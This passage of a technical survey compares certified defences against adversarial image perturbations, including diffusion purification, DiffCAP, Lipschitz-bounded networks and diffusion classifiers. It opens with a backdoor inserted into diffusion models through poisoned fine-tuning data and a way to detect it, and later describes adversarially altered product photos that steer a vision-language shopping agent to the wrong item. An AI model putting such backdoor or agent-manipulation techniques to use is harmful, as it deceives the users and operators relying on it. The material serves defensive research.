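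An attacker can also introduce the backdoor through fine-tuning. When patterned images made up 1% of the data used to fine-tune a clean model, the attack succeeded 74.9% of the time. Adversarially trained classifiers resisted the original backdoor fairly well, but much less so when the attacker prepared for them. Li, Pang and colleagues also propose checking a diffusion model by having it generate images from almost pure noise and then classifying them. A model with a backdoor that targets a single class produces suspiciously many images of that class. The results were less clear for backdoors designed to cause any wrong answer.

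### Segmentation

A segmentation network assigns a label, such as road, pavement or pedestrian, to every pixel. Each pixel's label is a function of the noisy image, so the smoothing theorem applies to each pixel separately, whether or not a diffusion denoiser processes the image first. The defender uses the same set of noise samples for all the pixels, counts the votes for each one, and abstains wherever the top label's lead is too small for the required radius.

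This gives a valid certificate only if the defender accounts for the number of statements, one per pixel. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so with a failure probability of 0.001 per pixel, about fifty certificates per image could be false. For all of them to be true at once with 99.9% confidence, the defender can set the failure probability for each pixel to $0.001/50{,}176$. This reduces the largest radius from 3.20σ to 2.92σ with 10,000 draws, and from 1.50σ to 0.98σ with 100 draws.

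The certified pixels keep their labels under any perturbation in the ball, but the pixels on which the system abstains have no such guarantee. Abstentions are likely to cluster at object edges, where a blurred or slightly shifted outline changes the vote. A map with 90% of its pixels certified could still miss a distant pedestrian, so evaluations should report the certified share for each class, alongside the share that is correct.

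### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and writes an answer. If it is prompted to choose from a fixed list, the denoiser and the VLM together form a base classifier, and the vote gives a certificate. The certificate covers changes to the image for that exact prompt, so a reworded prompt needs a new certificate.

Free text is harder to certify because a model can describe the same picture in many ways, so it may not produce any one sentence most of the time. The defender can instead certify a property of the text, such as whether it mentions a weapon. Any fixed rule for deciding this counts as post-processing, so the proof still holds. The rest of the description can still change inside the ball. The VLM also has to run once for every draw.

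#### DiffCAP and its recovery region

DiffCAP is a purifier for vision-language models (VLMs) with a theorem that resembles a certificate (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*). It adds noise to the image in small steps. After each step, an image encoder turns the noisy image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. When two successive embeddings are similar enough, DiffCAP stops adding noise, runs the reverse process once and passes the result to the VLM. The similarity threshold comes from 100 pairs of clean and attacked images.

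Their theorem describes a "provable recovery region". Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the most frequent label's share among noisy copies of the clean image, and $p_2$ an upper bound on any other label's share. If the noise level satisfies

$$\sigma(t)>\frac{2\,\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)},$$

then noisy copies of the attacked image have the same most frequent label. This is the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues, solved for the noise level instead of the radius.

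The theorem does not certify DiffCAP's output. It applies to the noisy image before denoising, but the VLM receives the denoised image. It also applies to the most frequent label over many noisy copies, but DiffCAP makes only one copy. If a label wins on 60% of copies, a single run still gives a different label 40% of the time. The required noise level depends on the size of the perturbation and on the vote shares for the clean image, and DiffCAP has neither value. DiffCAP stops adding noise when the embeddings stabilise, and the proof does not guarantee that the noise has reached the required level by then.

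The stated conditions are also very strict. The same $p_1$ and $p_2$ must hold at every depth, including the last, where the image has a weight of less than 0.01. The theorem further requires the noise schedule's starting rate, 0.1 in the experiments, to be at least

$$M=\log\Big(1+\Big(\tfrac{2\|\delta\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)}\Big)^2\Big).$$

An l-infinity perturbation of 2/255 on a 224 × 224 image can have an l2 norm of 3.0. For the certificate to cover it, the correct label's share of the vote would have to be within one part in $10^{20}$ of 100%. A weaker condition on the schedule would be enough for the proof, and the vote shares matter only at the depth in use. With both corrections, the result reduces to the ordinary smoothing theorem, which certifies a vote at a fixed noise level.

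DiffCAP therefore has only measured results. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, the VLM LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.1% on clean images and zero under an attack of size 4/255 that was not adapted to the defence. DiffCAP raised the score under attack to 28.9%, compared with 22.2% for DiffPure, but lowered the clean score to 28.3%. It took about 1.1 seconds per image, roughly half as long as DiffPure.

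Fu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence, at a budget of 8/255. LLaVA with DiffCAP scored 21.7% on TextVQA and 66.9% on VQAv2, a more general set of questions. But those attacks approximated the purifier's gradient and ran for 50 iterations with three noise draws, far fewer than the 200 iterations and 20 draws in the stronger tests of DiffPure. They were weak even against a model with no purifier. The standard attack cut the COCO captioning score of undefended OpenFlamingo, another VLM, from 90.1 to 4.7, while the attack meant for DiffCAP cut it only to 29.2. The white-box results are therefore weak evidence of how DiffCAP would fare against a determined attacker.

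### Purifiers in front of agents

Some agents use a VLM to read a web page as an image and act on it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested diffusion purifiers in this setting. Their agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, received an image of a 960 × 540 page with five product cards and had to pick the requested product. The attacker altered the photograph on one wrong card to make the agent choose it. A second task used TextVQA photographs at their original resolution.

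The main attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. On the shop pages, the attacker could change each pixel value in the photograph by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The strongest attacks also had to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, which images on the web often undergo.

Lin and colleagues compared the purifiers with JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels and plain random noise. Each cheap transformation was set to cost no more clean accuracy than DC-4, a four-step version of a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC). DC adds more noise to the regions that get most attention from the model. The other purifiers were SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each input, DiffCAP, and a plain purifier with one fixed noise level. The attacks in the last column were optimised through the defence itself:

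| Defence (web-shop pages) | Clean accuracy lost | Accuracy, attacker unaware of defence | Accuracy, attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Three bits per value | 3.0 points | 40.0% | – |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 85.0% | 57.5% |
| Fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 83.3% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 31.7% | 10.0% |

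The attack succeeded on 37 of 60 pages without a defence, so the low-compute transformations barely helped. JPEG at quality 10 reached 68.3% but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy. DC-4 also did better on 273 new pages against a slightly wider set of attacks (83.2% compared with at most 44.0%), and with a second VLM (78.3% compared with 28.3%).

The results in the last column are less certain. SSNI and DiffCAP were tested against the informed attacker on only 20 pages and the others on 60, so the standard error for DC-4 is over six points. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, accuracy with the fixed noise level fell by another 15 points, compared with 2.5 for DC-4. The 50.8% is therefore probably too high, as a stronger attack may succeed where this one failed. JPEG's fall to 8.3% is more conclusive because it comes from attacks that succeeded.

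Clean accuracy on text depended heavily on resolution. Shrinking each TextVQA photograph to the diffusion model's 256 × 256 pixels, as DC normally does, lowered accuracy by 35.7 points. Purifying overlapping tiles at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 runs, or 10.8 with the average score of four runs. A purifier's clean accuracy on ImageNet therefore gives little idea of how much accuracy an agent would lose when reading small text.

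None of these results is a certificate, and the usual formula could not certify DC, SSNI or DiffCAP, because each uses the unpurified input to decide where to add noise or how much to add. The fixed-level purifier could be certified. It also seems to lose little performance, since removing DC-4's attention mask changed accuracy by only 3.3 points, within the margin of error, and a fixed level was 18.3 points more robust than SSNI at the same clean accuracy. The implementer would have to add the noise once to the whole page before cutting it into tiles, because separate noise in each tile would give the purifier two or more noisy copies of the overlaps and reduce the certified radius.

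The certified radius would still be much smaller than this attack. The fixed level in the table corresponds to a noise level of about 0.36, so 10,000 draws could certify a radius of at most 1.15. A product photograph on the page is 176 × 176 pixels, and changing all its values by 64/255 produces an l2 norm of 76.5. Spread over the same photograph, the certified radius allows a change of just under one brightness level per value, compared with the attacker's 64. The certificate would also cover only one choice on one page, and only changes to the page's pixels. A false product description in readable text lies far outside the certified radius, and a purifier that works properly will preserve it.

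## Deciding between purification and other certified defences

A defender can get an l2 certificate without a purifier by training the classifier on noisy images, building a network whose output provably changes slowly with its input, or using the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Each option beats DDS on some measure but has a drawback that rules it out for some users.

### Classifiers trained end to end on noise

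Cohen and colleagues only added random noise to their classifier's training images. Later methods also make the predictions more consistent across noisy copies of an input. SmoothAdv finds a perturbation that misleads the average prediction over several noisy copies, then trains on it. MACER includes a differentiable version of the certified radius in the loss, so training increases it directly. Boosting averages several noise-trained networks, which makes the prediction vary less between copies, and DRT also trains the networks in such an ensemble to have different gradients. None of these methods uses a denoiser, and the certification procedure is the same as for DDS.

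Carlini and colleagues collected the published results and set DDS beside them. Each entry below uses the best of three noise levels, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset and radius | Best noise-trained classifier | DDS |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | MACER, 57.0% (68.0%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Boosting, 44.6% (57.0%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | DRT, 39.8% (49.8%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
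| ImageNet, 2.0 | DRT, 30.4% (49.8%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | DRT, 23.4% (49.8%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | SmoothAdv with extra data, 74.9% (84.3%) | 76.7% (88.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | SmoothAdv with extra data, 63.4% (80.1%) | 63.0% (88.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | Boosting, 52.4% (71.6%) | 45.3% (88.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | DRT, 39.8% (56.1%) | 32.1% (77.0%) |

On ImageNet, DDS and DRT are more fairly described as tied at radii 1.5 and 2.0, where DRT leads by less than two points on 1,000 photographs. Carlini and colleagues say that DDS leads up to radius 2, but their table shows DRT ahead from radius 1.5.

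Purification's lead at small radii comes mostly from the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained DDS's BEiT classifier on noisy images and used no denoiser, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was within a percentage point of DDS's.

The deficit at radius 3 has a different cause, which is that DDS is less consistent across noisy copies of the same photograph. At noise level 1.0, DDS labels more photographs correctly than DRT (60.0% against 49.8%), but 22% of its correct labels are certified to radius 3, compared with 47% of DRT's. A certificate for that radius allows only three dissenting votes in 10,000 at this noise level. The hallucinations that Carlini and colleagues suspect would exceed that limit even if they were rare, because a denoiser that invents the wrong object once in a thousand copies produces about ten dissenting votes. Nothing in the training of an off-the-shelf denoiser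 or classifier penalises such a rare error, whereas the methods above train against it.

If that explanation is right, a purifier that deals with inconsistency should catch up, and the evidence mostly supports this. DensePure, which takes an inner vote on every noisy copy, reached 25.8% at radius 3, about level with DRT given its test set of 500 photographs. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on adversarial noise gave 46.6% at radius 1.0, almost seven points above DRT. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, which introduced that fine-tuning, reports the opposite pattern on MNIST: classifiers without a denoiser lose certified accuracy faster than DDS as the radius grows.

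End-to-end training has also improved. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* trains a single network to label noisy images directly. It reports higher certified accuracy than DDS, DensePure and DiffSmooth, especially at large radii, in about the time that classical smoothing takes. On CIFAR-10, its largest gain over DDS is 6.4 points, at radius 0.5. In the ImageNet comparison, DDS and DensePure used a classifier with 81.35% accuracy that was the same size as the new model's base version. Matching the sizes makes the comparison fair, but the original DDS used a BEiT with 88.6% accuracy, so the result does not show that the new model beats DDS at its strongest.

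These classifiers also avoid the denoiser's computation. On ImageNet, even an ensemble of ten ResNet-50s would take about a fifth of the denoiser's time per draw.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest one. Write $F(x)$ for the list of scores. $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\|_2\le L\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

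The margin $M(x)$ is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. When the scores move by a total distance $s$, the gap between any two of them changes by at most $\sqrt2\,s$, which happens when one rises and the other falls by equal amounts. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore shrinks the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, and the label cannot change within

$$R=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

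With $L=1$ and a margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. A single pass through the network gives the margin and therefore the certificate, with no sampling and no failure probability.

A large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant $L$ is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image.

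The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network, the product is too large to be useful. For example, fifty layers with a constant of 1.2 give over 9,000. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and a loss that rewards large margins. Attention, the layer at the core of transformers such as ViT and BEiT, has no finite constant because the weights it applies to the input depend on that input. Defenders therefore cannot certify a pretrained transformer this way.

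The strongest recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Its optimiser moves each weight matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, so training never has to correct a matrix that has drifted far from that set. It also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some channels one pixel sideways, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a length-preserving convolution on a single channel can only shift it and possibly flip its sign.

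| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Radius 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million parameters, no extra data | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 512 million parameters, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The generated images come from a diffusion model, which is used here only in training and so adds nothing to the time per prediction. Prach and Lampert, whom Brau and colleagues cite, found that doubling the training set raises certified accuracy by about five points.

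When trained with the generated images, LipNeXt has higher clean accuracy than DDS (92.7% against 88.1%). Their certified accuracy is about equal at radius 0.14, based on interpolating DDS's published figures. At larger radii DDS has the higher certified accuracy, with 63.0% at radius 0.5 compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

On ImageNet, DDS certifies far more images than LipNeXt. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, has 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14 and 57.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for radius 1.0 has 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius and 41.0% clean accuracy. At the same radius, DDS certifies 54.3%, and the plain noise-trained ResNet-50 from Cohen and colleagues certified 37% in 2019. Larger networks improve certified accuracy slowly. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues used sixteen times as many parameters to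 raise it from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1.0, a gain of less than two percentage points per doubling.

Smoothing also works by limiting a Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues explain. For $\Phi^{-1}$ of a label's vote share, the limit is $1/\sigma$. The noise enforces this limit for any network, including a large pretrained transformer. A Lipschitz network instead needs a constraint on every layer, which probably accounts for much of the ImageNet gap.

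#### How much determinism is worth

Hu and colleagues argue that even a failure probability below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. They also argue that lowering this probability takes many more draws, but with a unanimous vote, reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of draws needed.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong in practice. Brau and colleagues describe how formal verification found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at radius 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples within that distance than could exist if the certificates were correct. A common method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and every certified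 radius too large.

LipNeXt trains in reduced precision with approximate updates, so its matrices are only nearly orthogonal between corrections. Each of its 32 blocks applies three of these matrices, and if each matrix had a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the certified radii would be 10% too large. A defender should compute an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of every stored matrix in high precision and divide the radius by the product of these bounds.

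### Diffusion classifiers

Some diffusion models take a class label as an extra input and denoise better when the label is right. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, certify a classifier built on this. It adds noise to the image, asks the model to reconstruct it under each label in turn, and returns the label with the smallest error:

$$\text{label}=\arg\min_y\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\big\|h(x+\sigma_t\epsilon,\sigma_t,y)-x\big\|^2 .$$

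Here $h$ is the model's estimate of the clean image, and $w_t$ is a fixed weight for each noise level. The negative of the sum is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the image given the label. If the classes are equally common, the label with the highest likelihood is also the most probable one, by Bayes' theorem. The classifier uses the bound instead of the likelihood because the likelihood can't be computed exactly.

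Averaging over noise makes these errors change smoothly with the image. The gradient of a neural network has no general bound, so Chen and colleagues move the derivative from the network to the Gaussian density, where they can bound it. The resulting Lipschitz constant does not grow with the number of pixels, and it gives a certificate for the unmodified diffusion classifier. The certified radii are small, with a maximum possible value of 0.39 and a measured average of 0.156, because the proof assumes the steepest possible slope all the way from the image to the decision boundary.

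#### Versions for noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing gives larger radii, but it needs a base classifier that can label a noisy copy $x_\tau$. Chen and colleagues derive a likelihood bound for noisy images and build two classifiers on it. The exact version adds further noise to $x_\tau$ and then predicts the image one step back in two ways, from the known noise process and from the model under each label. The label whose prediction agrees best wins. The approximate version first computes the one-shot estimate from $x_\tau$. It then checks how well the model recovers that estimate from a noisier copy $x_t$, given each label:

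$$\sum_{t>\tau} w_t\,\big\|h(x_\tau,\sigma_\tau)-h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)\big\|^2 .$$

The approximate version takes one more evaluation than the exact version and behaves like an ensemble of it. Both use only the noisy copy as input, so the usual radius formula applies.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 noise levels, the approximate version certified 68.8% of images at radius 0.5, against 60.0% for the exact version. With 1,000 noise levels, the approximate version had 91.2% clean accuracy and certified 82.2%, 70.7%, 54.5% and 38.2% at radii 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A simpler scheme, which purifies the image and then applies the original diffusion classifier, certified only 53.1% at radius 0.5, so adapting the classifier to noisy inputs clearly helps.

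Chen and colleagues report a lead of 14.5 points over DDS at radius 0.5, but they compare themselves with the DensePure paper's rerun of DDS, which scored lower than the original. Their lead over the original is 7.7 points, still almost four standard errors on their 512 test images. Part of that lead may come from the newer EDM network, which added about three points to one-shot denoising at this radius. They also used a tenth as many draws as DDS, which slightly lowers their figures.

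#### Why the cost grows with the classes

The diffusion model takes the label as an input, so each candidate label needs separate evaluations. With $n$ draws, $T$ noise levels and $K$ classes, a certificate takes about $nTK$ evaluations. For 10,000 draws, 1,000 levels and ten classes, that is 100 million evaluations, or about 25 hours per image at the speed of the CIFAR-10 denoiser timed earlier. (Chen and colleagues print figures ten times higher for both this method and DensePure, so their comparison between the two still holds.) ImageNet has a thousand classes, so the same settings would take a hundred times as many evaluations.

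Two changes reduce the computation. The first is to use the same noisy samples for every class, so that random variation in the noise affects all the errors alike and mostly cancels when the classifier compares them. With this change, eight noise levels were enough to keep the ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The second is a "sift-and-refine" search, which discards unlikely classes early and compares only the rest carefully. Chen and colleagues report that the two changes together reduce computation by a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

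With the search, certified accuracy on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels with 1,000 draws was 38.3% at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1.0. DDS reached 30.7% and 21.7% in the same table, but it used a small classifier and no extra data, so the gap is weak evidence of how DDS with BEiT would compare.

In *Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness*, Mei, Dong and Xu (2025) remove the dependence on the number of classes. They give each class a fixed pattern as its "image label" and train a small diffusion model to turn any photograph into the pattern for its class. The predicted class is the one whose pattern is nearest to the model's output. Their network has 9.39 million parameters and runs for four steps, which takes 27 billion operations per image, compared with 14 trillion for DiffPure and about one billion for a ResNet-18.

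They offer no certificate. The attack used in their main comparison with DiffPure only approximates gradients, and tests of this kind have made diffusion defences look more robust than they were before. A defender could apply randomised smoothing to this classifier, as to any other, but would first have to train it on noisy images.

### The methods side by side

The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. For methods that vote over noisy copies of the input, the number of passes is based on 100 copies, which is enough to predict a label but too few for a useful certificate.

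| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 1.0 | Extra data | Training needed | Passes per label | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ensemble (Boosting) | 60.4% (76.8%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | None | Several classifiers per noise level | 100 per classifier | Probabilistic |
| DDS | 63.0% (88.1%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | For the classifier | None | 200 | Probabilistic |
| DensePure | 64.6% (87.6%)† | 67.0% (80.2%)† | For the classifier | None | 44,000 | Probabilistic |
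| Diffusion classifier, Chen and colleagues | 70.7% (91.2%)† | 32.8% (43.5%)* | None | None, given a class-conditional diffusion model | 1,000,000 (CIFAR-10) | Probabilistic |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | 55.8% (92.7%)* | 22.4% (41.0%) | Generated images, CIFAR-10 only | Whole network | 1 | Deterministic |
| Adversarial training | 74% under attack* | – | 300 million generated images | Whole network | 1 | None |

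A dagger marks a test on about 500 images, where differences of a few points mean little. An asterisk marks an entry that is not comparable with the rest of its column. The diffusion classifier's ImageNet figure is for 64 × 64 images, LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 figure is for radius 0.42, and the last row is a score under l-infinity attacks of 8/255.

### When each choice is reasonable

DDS suits a defender who needs l2 radii up to about 1, has good pretrained networks, and cannot or does not want to train. With more computation, DensePure extends this to larger radii. A defender who can train should start with the largest classifier they can train on noisy data, and add a denoiser, as in DiffSmooth, only if the gain on a validation set justifies the extra time.

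A Lipschitz-bounded network makes sense when a device has time for only one pass per image, or when the certificate must have no sampling error. The task should have few classes and require only a small radius. LipNeXt performs about as well as DDS at a radius of 0.14, which is less than one brightness level per color value when spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

The diffusion classifier has the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at small radii, but it is too slow for a live service. It could suit an offline job with a few hundred images and about ten classes.

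For l-infinity perturbations, the better defence depends on their size. On CIFAR-10, DDS has 63.0% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5, which also covers l-infinity perturbations of 2/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists classifiers designed for l-infinity certificates, and the best of them certifies 62.7% at 2/255, with only 79.8% clean accuracy. Covering 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74, and DDS certifies only 32.1% even at the smaller radius of 1.0. The specialised classifiers reach 35.3% at 8/255, with clean accuracy around 50%.

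Few applications can accept such low clean accuracy, so at 8/255 an uncertified defence is often the sensible choice. Adversarial training is the obvious candidate when the defender knows which kind of perturbation to expect. The best CIFAR-10 model that Brau and colleagues cite keeps 74% accuracy under attack, after training on 300 million generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves such training by using a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal, and the classifier still runs at its normal speed. The classifier is also easier to test because it needs no randomness at prediction time. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that depend on randomness because adaptive attacks often break them and they take more work to evaluate properly.

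An uncertified purifier is harder to justify. It makes most sense when the defender does not know what kind of perturbation to expect and attackers can only query the system. DiffPure has compared best with adversarially trained networks under these conditions. If the purifier qualifies for randomised smoothing, as DiffPure does, the defender should also certify a sample of images to measure how much of its robustness is proven.
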